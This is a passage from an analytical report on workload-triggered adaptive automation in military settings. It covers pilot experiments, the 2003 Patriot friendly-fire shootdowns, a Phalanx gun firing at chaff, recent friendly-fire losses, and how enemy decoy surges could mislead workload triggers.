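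A companion experiment with 60 people bears on the worry that operators under stress will forget to ask for help. All of them controlled the automation, but some could change it whenever they liked, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the effects of noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. Requiring a choice worked marginally better than the other two. So people with several hours' training recognised a harder situation and asked for more help, unlike most of Bailey's students. However, a flood of tracks leaves a person far less time to make that choice than noise does.

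### When the machine suggests and the person approves

In many designs between these two, the machine detects the overload and proposes a takeover, which the operator accepts or refuses. Operators no longer have to monitor their own workload, but they still have a decision to make. In Kaber and Riley's experiment with coloured squares and a gauge, people who had to obey the machine's messages did better than people who could treat them as suggestions. Kaber and Riley attributed the difference to the effort of weighing each suggestion. They tested only six students, so the result is weak evidence.

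Vogl and colleagues ran a stronger test at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each flew four 10-minute sessions on the laboratory's model-driven desktop simulation. In the voluntary sessions, a switch on the display turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided. In the forced sessions, the system moved the tasks by itself, and the pilot could neither start the automation nor cancel it. Half of the sessions of each type included a panel that explained the automation and showed the current workload estimate and the thresholds. The other half showed only the switches.

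Occasionally the simulation froze, the screen went white, and the pilots answered questions about what was going on. Some questions tested comprehension, such as which tasks the system had automated during the last round, and others tested projection, such as how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. The table gives averages for the four types of session.

| Measure | Forced, no explanation | Voluntary, no explanation | Forced, explained | Voluntary, explained |
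|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary takeover improved pilots' awareness compared with forced takeover. Comprehension averaged 0.84 in voluntary sessions and 0.64 in forced ones. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.58 for the awareness measures taken together and 0.63 for comprehension alone, both very large. Pilots also did much better on the radio task in the voluntary sessions.

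Part of the comprehension effect follows almost directly from what pilots were asked, however. One question was which tasks the system had automated, and a pilot who has just pressed the switch for a task will remember that better than one who was busy when the system took it. Losing track of what the automation is doing has contributed to accidents, but knowing this is different from knowing what is happening outside the aircraft. On the simplest questions, about the current state of the display, pilots scored lower in voluntary sessions (0.56 against 0.64).

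The effect size for trust was 0.34, but it came mainly from where pilots looked, and their own ratings of the system did not differ significantly. While the machine was running the fuel task, pilots spent about 26 percent of their viewing time on it in forced sessions and about 13 percent in voluntary sessions. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as better-judged trust. However, the automation scored only about 80 percent on that task, and other researchers would call the same behaviour complacency. The experiment did not test whether the pilots who watched less also missed more of the machine's errors.

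Vogl and colleagues' conclusion about explaining the automation does not fit their own figures. They state that the explanatory panel raised workload, with an effect size of 0.35, and recommend leaving it off in demanding phases of flight. Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights, differed significantly between displays with and without the panel, and both were better with it. Workload ratings, heart signals and pupil size showed no significant difference. Projection was also far better with the panel, averaging 0.63 against 0.29, although Vogl and colleagues attribute the advantage to the display without it.

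The mismatch may come from the analysis, which combined the measures into components using a statistical method that gives each component an arbitrary direction, so a higher combined score need not mean a heavier load. Either way, the averages give no grounds for hiding explanations. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that showing people more about how the automation works made them more accurate in deciding when to use it, and that letting them choose how much to see brought no further benefit. *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 review of adaptive automation for industry, likewise recommends switches that the user can understand and quickly override.

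The pilots in the forced sessions had no override, so the experiment compared voluntary takeover with its strictest alternative. A system that acts at once but lets the operator reverse the action might keep much of the benefit. The workload signal was also unusually good, because the model took the tasks from the simulation's script. Pilots therefore rarely had to judge whether a suggestion was mistaken, which they would have to do more often with a noisy body sensor. The task was a low-fidelity desktop simulation without motion, danger or an opponent.

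The experiment gives only weak evidence that busy pilots neglect suggestions. The modelled workload was somewhat higher in the voluntary sessions (25.3 versus 22.7), but the difference was not statistically significant. Pilots leaving some suggestions unanswered could produce such a difference. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, and would give pilots a clear reason and a fast way back to manual control. The evidence for automatic action is also best for time-critical faults. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found in 2000 that automation triggered by critical events improved people's handling of severe accidents in a simulated plant.

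### What a switch costs afterwards

Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1992 that performance would dip just after people regained a task. Rowan looked for such after-effects in a 2023 dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. He ran three experiments, with 40 participants each, on NASA's version of the multitasking simulation that Bailey's students used, and compared measured workload with IMPRINT models of the same work. Workload stayed raised for a while after a task moved between manual and automatic control. A model that adds up only the current tasks leaves out this lingering workload, so it will overstate how much a takeover relieves the operator.

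Some of the extra work probably goes into finding out what has changed. Rowan discusses how hard it can be to tell which mode such a system is in. In 2025, an Air Force project was still looking for displays that would make operators notice a change of control, according to ORISE, an institute that places researchers in US government laboratories.

Other experiments have found a loss of awareness. Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar switched control of a robot according to a workload model and found that operators' situation awareness dropped immediately after a switch. Dorneich and colleagues used brain signals to trigger help under high workload, and people performed better than they did unaided but temporarily lost awareness. Le Blanc and Oxstrand, who summarise both studies, complain that few experiments measure whether an operator can resume manual control after the automation fails.

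The residue matters most when surges are short. Suppose, for illustration, that each switch takes 10 seconds of the operator's extra attention, to take in the change and rearrange the work, and that the takeover saves 20 seconds a minute. A takeover and a handback together take 20 seconds, so the machine must keep the task for at least a minute before the operator gains anything. The actual figures depend on the task, but with these, the NASA loop that switched every 14 seconds could not have saved the operator any time on a task like identifying tracks.

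The residue also changes the rule for handback. The gap between the two thresholds has to cover the time the operator needs to rebuild a picture of the returned work, as well as the load of that work:

handback threshold ≤ takeover threshold − load of the returned work − (time needed to rebuild the picture ÷ time allowed for it)

Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to reassess a track the machine has been handling, and 2 seconds a minute to keep up with a familiar one. If the system returns one track at a time and allows a minute for each, reassessment takes 13 percent of that minute and keeping up with the track takes another 3 percent. With a takeover threshold of 80 percent, the system should wait until the operator's load has fallen to about 63 percent, or 19 tracks. Without the reassessment time, it could return a track at 77 percent. If it returns ten tracks together and allows five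 minutes, it should wait until the operator has only 6 tracks left.

### When the automation fails

An adaptive system can return a task at a quiet moment, but it may fail at any time. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to find out how the degree of automation affects people when the automation works and when it fails. The degree is higher when the machine does more of a task alone, and when it handles later stages, such as choosing an action instead of only gathering information.

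More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. This harm was most likely once the automation selected actions as well as helping people analyse information. These results are less reassuring than the 2010 analysis Wickens cited, in which more automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failures.

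A naval takeover can cross that boundary even if the machine's analysis stays the same. In the Dutch design, the machine labels tracks at all four levels, but the ship acts on those labels only at the two higher ones. A surge moves tracks from the lower levels to the higher ones, which puts the operator in the condition that the meta-analysis associates with poor recovery, when a mistake would do the most harm. A veto helps only if the operator can still judge the case, and Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war failed to intervene when their system misidentified friendly aircraft.

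Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber's defence of such predictions, doubt that findings of this kind carry over to complex workplaces. They hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that complex ones behave too unpredictably for anyone to deduce an operator's performance from laboratory data. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that any effect would be the same size on a warship, but a weaker reason to expect no effect there, since a ship's operator also has to regain a picture of the situation that another person or a machine has been maintaining.

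### Returning to a task in mid-surge

Tasks can return to the operator in the middle of a surge if the machine fails, meets a track it cannot identify, or is overridden by the operator. The operator with 24 of the 34 tracks is already at the 80 percent ceiling. If the machine fails, the other ten tracks return at once. Keeping up with all 34 would take 68 seconds of work a minute, and reassessing the ten unfamiliar tracks would add a one-time 80 seconds. Even if ten of the other 24 aircraft left the area at that moment, the operator would have only 12 spare seconds a minute and would need almost seven minutes to catch up.

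An operator who had kept all 34 tracks would also be overloaded, and would have skipped some tracks and seen others only briefly. But they would know which ones they had skipped, and would have watched the rest change course, speed or height. The operator who takes back the ten tracks has not seen those changes. The display can replay some of them, but watching the replay takes time away from the other 24.

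The returning operator also has to decide what to do with the machine's labels. The Dutch design keeps the operator's earlier labels, but they date from before the takeover. Accepting the machine's newer labels is quick, and it is sensible if a power fault or a lost connection caused the failure. If the operator intervened because one label looked wrong, the other nine are also in doubt, and checking them means doing the work that the takeover was meant to spare the operator.

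## Air defence and aircraft systems in service

Armed forces already use machines that take over judgements when an attack is too fast, or involves too many objects, for people to handle. The evidence on these machines comes from accident inquiries and service records, which have no comparison group. In the air defence systems described here, a crew or commander selects the automatic mode, and as far as public records show, none switches modes based on measured workload. Their history therefore helps show what happens when a machine takes over under pressure, but it is only indirect evidence about workload triggers.

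### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Much of what is public about its crews comes from Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software helps with each step, but the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which corresponds to the veto level in de Greef and Arciszewski's scheme.

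Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its firing logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence what the software did. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the mode.

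The 1991 Gulf War changed that practice. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe an operator who does this as "trading control to the computer". The takeover is therefore voluntary, at least for the operator. The Army considered the Scud engagements a triumph, but outside analysts such as Theodore Postol argued that Patriot had missed many of its targets. Crews also reported near misses with friendly aircraft.

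After the war, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley's 2007 review, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine and destroyed friendly aircraft in the other two, killing three airmen.

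The first was a British Tornado, which Patriot's software classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery therefore appeared to be under attack, and the rules allowed its crew to fire in self-defence. They had less than 10 seconds to decide. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that later inquiries found the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

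Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby. They left the batteries in automatic mode, so the software could still choose a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Soon afterwards, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F-18.

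Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. He later described a different error, in which there was a false track and the F-18 happened to be nearby. If the later account is right, an operator could have checked the F-18's own track and found nothing wrong with it.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, pilots who switched the automation themselves better understood what it was doing. That advantage probably doesn't extend to someone higher in the chain of command, who gives orders to crews whose equipment other people have set. The order to ready the launchers also served as consent to fire at whatever target the software had chosen.

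### What two in eleven means

Two of the 11 engagements were wrong, and that 18 percent share alarmed the Army. With so few engagements, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent. The 18 percent is also a share of engagements, which is very different from the share of aircraft that the software misjudged.

If Patriot radars tracked 10,000 friendly flights during the invasion, a number chosen for illustration, two mistakes would be an error rate of 0.02 percent. An operator who had watched the software handle thousands of aircraft correctly would have good reason to trust it. But because real missiles were so rare, nearly one in five of its engagements would be wrong. An operator needs to know this second rate when the system is about to fire, and routine experience does not reveal it.

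Nobody knows whether semi-automatic mode would have saved the Tornado. An operator who had to approve the launch would still have seen the wrong label, had only a few seconds to decide, and been trained to trust the system.

### Why the crews did not intervene

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence centre, asked the laboratory what had caused the losses. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews were underloaded until a sudden demand arrived, and it did not take a large number of tracks to cause either shootdown. A workload trigger would have had little to measure until the last few seconds, when the crew was already trying to rebuild its picture of the situation.

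The laboratory's team traced the problem to the designers, who had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without checking that people could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army assumed, without testing this, that operators would compensate, and their training did not cover the problem. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and judged the crews' standard too low for such a lethal weapon. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the manual requires human control.

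He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, and the boards' full reports are classified. But the Army's board raised the same failings in training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing scenarios that include surprises.

The Army's board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

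### What changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile usually leaves too little time to get that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the restriction on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

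Weapon Safe, a later and less drastic modification, requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article by the same psychologist in Armed Forces Journal. Keeping launchers on standby had also prevented automatic firing, but a single order removed that protection for every track at once, whereas consent under Weapon Safe applies to one track. Giving consent takes time, and an operator who has only seconds may approve whatever the software proposes.

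The Army also tried moving the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser. It tested this arrangement together with software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Friendly-fire errors remained frequent, as did the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. However, the soldiers had not reached their training goals before the test, so it could not show whether the team or the software had helped.

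Training has improved more in content than in length. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 and teach crews to question the system's classifications. The laboratory demonstrated a more intensive kind of practice with soldiers from an operational unit and got good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but teaching methods changed little. Soldiers also change jobs before they become fully proficient. The Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, warned that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that crews in tests still made errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

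Hawley nevertheless supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. He also warns against trusting the machine too little to give it the freedom that such an attack requires. Patriot's record is therefore much stronger evidence against leaving automatic mode on among friendly aircraft when the crew cannot check it than against using that mode for a mass missile attack.

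### A gun that fired at decoys

Twelve years earlier, a Phalanx gun had fired on an object that nobody intended as a target. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that ships use as a last defence against missiles. When a crew sets it to "auto-engage", it can lock on to a target and fire by itself.

The speed of anti-ship missiles is a good reason for the auto-engage setting. Early on 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces on the coast of Kuwait fired two Silkworm missiles at a group of allied ships that included the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. One fell into the sea. The other flew towards the Missouri at 605 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, or about a kilometre every three seconds. A British destroyer shot it down. The Missouri's crew had switched the ship's four Phalanx guns to auto-engage, but the guns did not fire.

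TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the accident happened that afternoon, during a false alarm. The crew of another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting metal strips meant to draw a missile away. The cloud drifted down between the two American ships. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already on auto-engage, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

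There is little official confirmation of the accident. The Navy's published history of the Jarrett covers the morning attack but omits the afternoon. TWZ cites a statement on the accident, released about six months after the war, in which the Navy described the damage as superficial.

People first mistook smoke for a missile launch. They had also set the gun to act without further approval, so their mistake led to a second one by the machine. The chaff looked like a target to radar, as designed, but it deceived an ally's radar. An enemy could use decoys in the same way, although none did here. With a real missile seconds away, waiting for a person to inspect the target could have led to the loss of the ship, and the crews had seen such a missile that morning.

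### Friendly aircraft lost since 2024

Recent shootdowns show how easily people and equipment misidentify aircraft in crowded conditions, but they offer little evidence about automation. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 belonging to the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found the loss entirely avoidable and attributed it to miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment.

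Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes an air picture that filled quickly with friendly aircraft returning to the carrier while other tracks also needed attention. The data link that shared aircraft positions between ships had been dropping out. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft sometimes showed old information or failed to match a signal to the right track. Much of the difficulty therefore came from missing or wrong data, which automation would not have corrected by taking over operators' tasks.

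On 2 March 2026, early in the US campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

The "air defences" may have been a fighter rather than missile batteries on the ground. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and hit all three aircraft while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026), TWZ could not confirm this account but found it plausible because of the damage visible on one aircraft and because everyone survived,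 which would be less likely after hits from large ground-launched missiles.

Investigators have not publicly explained why the Kuwaitis misidentified the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the known facts still did not fully explain the error. New Lines Magazine presented the incident as a warning about AI, but neither CENTCOM nor the Congressional Research Service mentions automation. If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot fired on the aircraft and no automatic ground battery was involved.

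A similar loss followed on 4 December 2026, when a US aircraft shot down a US F-16 after Iranian drones and missiles threatened ships near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, quotes the military's phrase "incorrect targeting". The pilot survived, and the investigation is still open.

These cases cannot show whether people or machines misidentify aircraft more often, because inquiries examine mistaken shootdowns and nobody publishes a comparable record of the friendly aircraft that crews or software correctly left alone.

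### A takeover with a narrow task

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on some American fighters can take control without the pilot's approval. It entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground height. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. By the early 2020s the US Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten F-16 pilots.

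This is a forced takeover triggered by a critical event. It often helps pilots who could not have responded to a warning because they had lost consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the case for automatic action is strongest in this situation.

The software can also calculate when it must act. Ignoring the time needed to roll level, the height an aircraft loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly:

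height lost = speed² × (1 − cosine of the dive angle) ÷ net upward acceleration

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second in a 30-degree dive descends at 125 metres a second. If it pulls up at five times the force of gravity, its net acceleration is about 39 metres per second squared, since gravity cancels part of the pull, and it loses about 215 metres before levelling off. A pilot who starts pulling up at 500 metres therefore has more than two seconds to spare, and the system does not need to intervene. These figures are illustrative, and a real system adds a margin for errors in the map and in its measurements.

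The system waits until the last moment to intervene, which keeps false interventions rare because a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up by then. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can override it, and the takeover lasts only seconds, so they have little to catch up on when they regain control. A needless pull-up could still be dangerous in combat, since it might expose a low-flying aircraft to enemy fire, but it usually does far less harm than a crash or a false Patriot launch.

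The system's task is also easier, because the ground does not move and the software does not have to tell friend from foe. To mislead it, an enemy would have to corrupt the aircraft's own position or height data.

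## Whether takeover removes the human when deception is most likely

The F-16's ground-avoidance software deals with a hazard that does not move, whereas an air defence crew faces an opponent. The main objection to workload-triggered automation in combat, that a surge would take judgements away from people just when an enemy is most likely to be deceiving the sensors, depends on five premises:

1. Attackers cause surges, or choose when they happen.
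2. A surge sets off the trigger.
3. The takeover stops the human from judging what the sensors show.
4. The machine makes more mistakes than a person does on deceptive inputs.
5. An overloaded person would still have done better than the machine.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. For example, if the machine recognises decoys as well as a person does, letting it make the judgements does no harm, whoever caused the surge. Plenty of evidence shows that attackers create surges, but very little directly compares people and machines on deceptive inputs.

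### Surges that attackers create

The best-documented surges are Russia's drone raids on Ukraine. The Royal United Services Institute found that strikes now usually open with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys meant to saturate the air defences (summarised in Breaking Defense, 2026). The decoys are cheap drones such as the Gerbera and the Parodiya. Russia was still using both in a raid of 127 drones on the night before 6 December 2026, according to *Масована атака на Україну* (Алєксєєв, 2026).

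Decoys make up a fairly steady share of the drones. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* put their share at about 40 percent in October 2025, and Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gave 30 to 40 percent for May 2026. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) reports Russian plans for about 50,000 decoys alongside 60,000 attack drones, which would raise the share to about 45 percent.

In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) gives figures for single raids and describes the decoys' main purpose as distracting attention and exhausting the defences. The table shows the four massive raids of December 2025. The decoy shares and the row for the other nights are calculated from the published numbers.

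| Night in December 2025 | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoy share | Hits | Strike drones that hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 653 | 300 | 54% | 60 | 20% |
| 12–13 | 460 | 270 | 41% | 48 | 18% |
| 22–23 | 635 | 400 | 37% | 39 | 10% |
| 26–27 | 519 | 300 | 42% | 25 | 8% |
| All other nights | 2,864 | 1,795 | 37% | 714 | 40% |

Russia sent about 250 decoys on each of the four raid nights and about 40 on an average other night, but the decoys' share of all drones rose only from 37 to 44 percent. The claim that deception peaks during a surge is therefore clearly true of the number of false targets defenders must judge, which is about six times higher, but only barely true of the chance that any one object is false.

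The mass raids also had the lowest hit rates, but this may not mean that saturation fails. Anokhin links high hit rates to targets near the border or the front, where drones have a short flight, and some of the largest raids went deep into the country. The drones in a mass raid also use up the defences so that the much more expensive missiles sent with them get through.

Russia varied the tactic during 2026. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* noted fewer very large waves early in the year, presumably because numbers had not brought more success. Very large waves had returned by May, and Welsch counted 892 drones in a single wave on 13 May. In July Russia launched 15 percent fewer drones than in June, yet the share that Ukraine intercepted fell from 90.1 to 86.8 percent. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) attributes this mainly to faster, jet-powered models, so speed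 can strain a defence even when numbers fall. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) reports that the largest attack in November had 707 drones and the smallest 96. Ukraine also launches surges. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down 918 Ukrainian drones in the night before 3 December 2026, according to *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

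These counts cover the defences of whole countries, with many crews. They show that attackers create surges that include false targets, but not how many objects each operator had to judge, how such a surge affects one person at a console, or whether any system shifted work according to operators' workload.

Computer security researchers have modelled attackers who overload people on purpose. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a server so many requests that it cannot serve its real users. Huang and Zhu applied this idea to the analysts who check security alerts in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021). In their model, the attacker launches many feints, which take few resources and are meant only to raise alerts, so that the analysts run out of attention and overlook the real attack. In a second paper, *RADAMS* (2021), they simulated 24-hour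 shifts in a centre that protects industrial plants. They also found that a flood heavy enough to be truly destructive takes more resources than the attacker can bear, a limit they call the attacker's dilemma. The fewer resources the feints take, the weaker this limit becomes. Both papers rely on theory and simulation and have no data from a real attack of this kind.

Most workload surges at sea may still have innocent causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a warship has 100 surges a year caused by fishing fleets and busy shipping lanes and 2 caused by an enemy. Then 98 percent of takeovers happen when nobody is deceiving the sensors, and they bring whatever benefit adaptive automation usually brings. The design would do more harm than good overall only if a takeover in a hostile surge did more than 50 times as much harm as a takeover in an ordinary surge did good. That is possible, since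 a takeover in a hostile surge could lead to the loss of the ship or an airliner.

### How each trigger responds to a deceptive surge

The experiments on workload triggers had no opponent trying to set them off, so the following points are inferences from how the triggers work.

An attacker can partly control any count of tracks by launching decoys, because sensors add a decoy to the count before anyone knows what it is. More than half of the 653 drones launched on 5–6 December 2025 were decoys. The Dutch naval design also counts ambiguous tracks separately, so an object that behaves oddly is counted twice. Decoys do add to the operator's overload, since a person has to look at each one to dismiss it, but the count doesn't show who caused the overload.

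Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a way to avoid this problem for submarine crews who review cyber security alerts. Their system, which they have not yet tested, would estimate a crew's load from data that the submarine already records, such as depth, manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. It would estimate exposure to attack separately, based on whether outside communications are active, and respond differently to a busy crew and a vulnerable one. The proposal excludes some measurements, including the volume of alerts unrelated to cyber security, partly because an adversary may influence them.

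The separation is sensible, but Conklin and colleagues apply it unevenly. More than 15 nearby vessels would set the load to high, and an enemy can influence that number too. They also list "the alert volume itself" among the inputs to their estimate of the crew's capacity. An intruder can cause more cyber alerts, which could make the crew seem to have less capacity.

Triggers based on reaction time can mistake careful checking for slow performance. In Huang and Zhu's simulation, an analyst needs 20 seconds on average to inspect a high-priority alert from a real attack and 8 seconds for a high-priority feint. An analyst who gives each alert the time it needs therefore averages 8 seconds when all the alerts are feints and 14 when half are real. A system that took over whenever the average passed 12 seconds would remove work from this analyst for inspecting real attacks properly, but would never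 take over from one who dismissed every alert in 5 seconds.

The number of disagreements between human and machine, which de Greef and Arciszewski use as a sign of overload, is even more misleading. Suppose that 8 of 34 tracks are attackers that resemble airliners, and the machine labels all eight neutral. An officer who recognises all eight as attackers disagrees with the machine eight times, while an officer who also mistakes them for airliners has no disagreements. A trigger based on this count would take work away only from the officer who recognised the attackers.

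Bodily signals have the same fault in a milder form, because effort and overload produce similar signals. If a naval system worked like NASA's brain-based loop, it might take a suspicious track away from an operator because the operator had begun to concentrate on it. An enemy has much less control over an operator's pulse than over the track count, though a frightening attack can raise the pulse.

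An attacker can influence a model that predicts workload from a list of tasks, because each false track adds tasks to the list. The model may also respond late, because its task times come from ordinary work and a good decoy takes longer to judge than an ordinary object.

When takeover is triggered by a critical event, such as an unidentified track crossing a set range, a decoy can trigger it just as a missile can. The objection that takeover removes the human when deception is most likely is weaker here, because the time to respond really is limited. If the operator has not judged the track before that time runs out, the only alternative to the machine's judgement may be no judgement at all.

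Combining several measurements protects less against deception than against random false alarms. Suppose that a track count, a reaction time and a disagreement count each give a false alarm 10 percent of the time. If the false alarms are independent, all three occur together only once in a thousand cases, so a designer can trust a trigger that requires all three. But a deceptive surge raises the track count, slows a careful operator and adds disagreements all at once, so the three measurements together provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

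Letting the operator decide when to switch doesn't remove the problem. The crews who set Patriot and the Phalanx gun to fire automatically chose that setting because they expected missiles. But an operator who finds something odd about a surge in workload can decline to hand over tasks, and the automatic measurements can't detect that suspicion.

### Whether the operator stops judging

A takeover removes the human from judging sensor data only if the machine takes over that task. If it takes over navigation, radio calls or checklists instead, the operator still judges the data and has more time to do it, so a workload surge that triggers this kind of help does not help the attacker.

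When the automation takes over the judgement itself, the effect depends on the level of automation. At the Dutch design's *veto* level, the operator can still reverse the machine's label, so formally a human is still judging. But heavy load narrows attention, and people can miss what lies outside the part of the display they are working on. Conklin and colleagues warn that a system like theirs, which handles more alerts by itself when load is high, could train its operators to approve its decisions without checking them.

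Which tracks the machine takes over also matters. An enemy can deceive the sensors by making a harmless object look dangerous (a decoy) or a dangerous one look harmless (a disguise). De Greef and Arciszewski's rule for choosing tracks would give the machine the routine ones. A decoy looks doubtful, so it would stay with the operator and use up attention during the surge, while a disguised attacker looks routine and would go to the machine.

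Under the opposite rule, the system would take the most demanding tracks first to relieve the operator as quickly as possible. It would then judge most of the decoys itself and leave the disguised attackers to an operator working through what looked like ordinary traffic. Neither rule protects against both kinds of deception, and an enemy can use both at once. These too are inferences from the design rules, since no trial has compared the two rules under deception.

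### Whether people are harder to deceive

The evidence for this premise is thin. The most direct statement comes from a September 2025 assessment by Snake Island Institute of fake weapons on the ground in Ukraine, such as inflatable aircraft and dummy artillery. Drone operators now compare several sensors, watch how an object behaves and check it against databases, and some use AI to recognise decoys. The institute nevertheless judged that full automation "remains out of reach" and that the human factor was still decisive. This is an expert judgement rather than a measured comparison, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

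Frontliner reports that Ukrainian air defence systems cannot distinguish attack drones from decoys. This is evidence that machines are easy to deceive, but an operator looking at the same radar data may do no better. People have an advantage when they can get information the machine lacks, for example from a camera, a radio call or a message from the coastguard, or when they can ask why an airliner would be flying there at that moment. The machine may be better at comparing many tracks at once, and could detect that thirty objects have suspiciously similar radar echoes.

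People are also easy to deceive. In the Gulf War, sailors mistook oil-well smoke for a missile launch. An operator who expects an attack is likely to interpret an unclear track as part of it.

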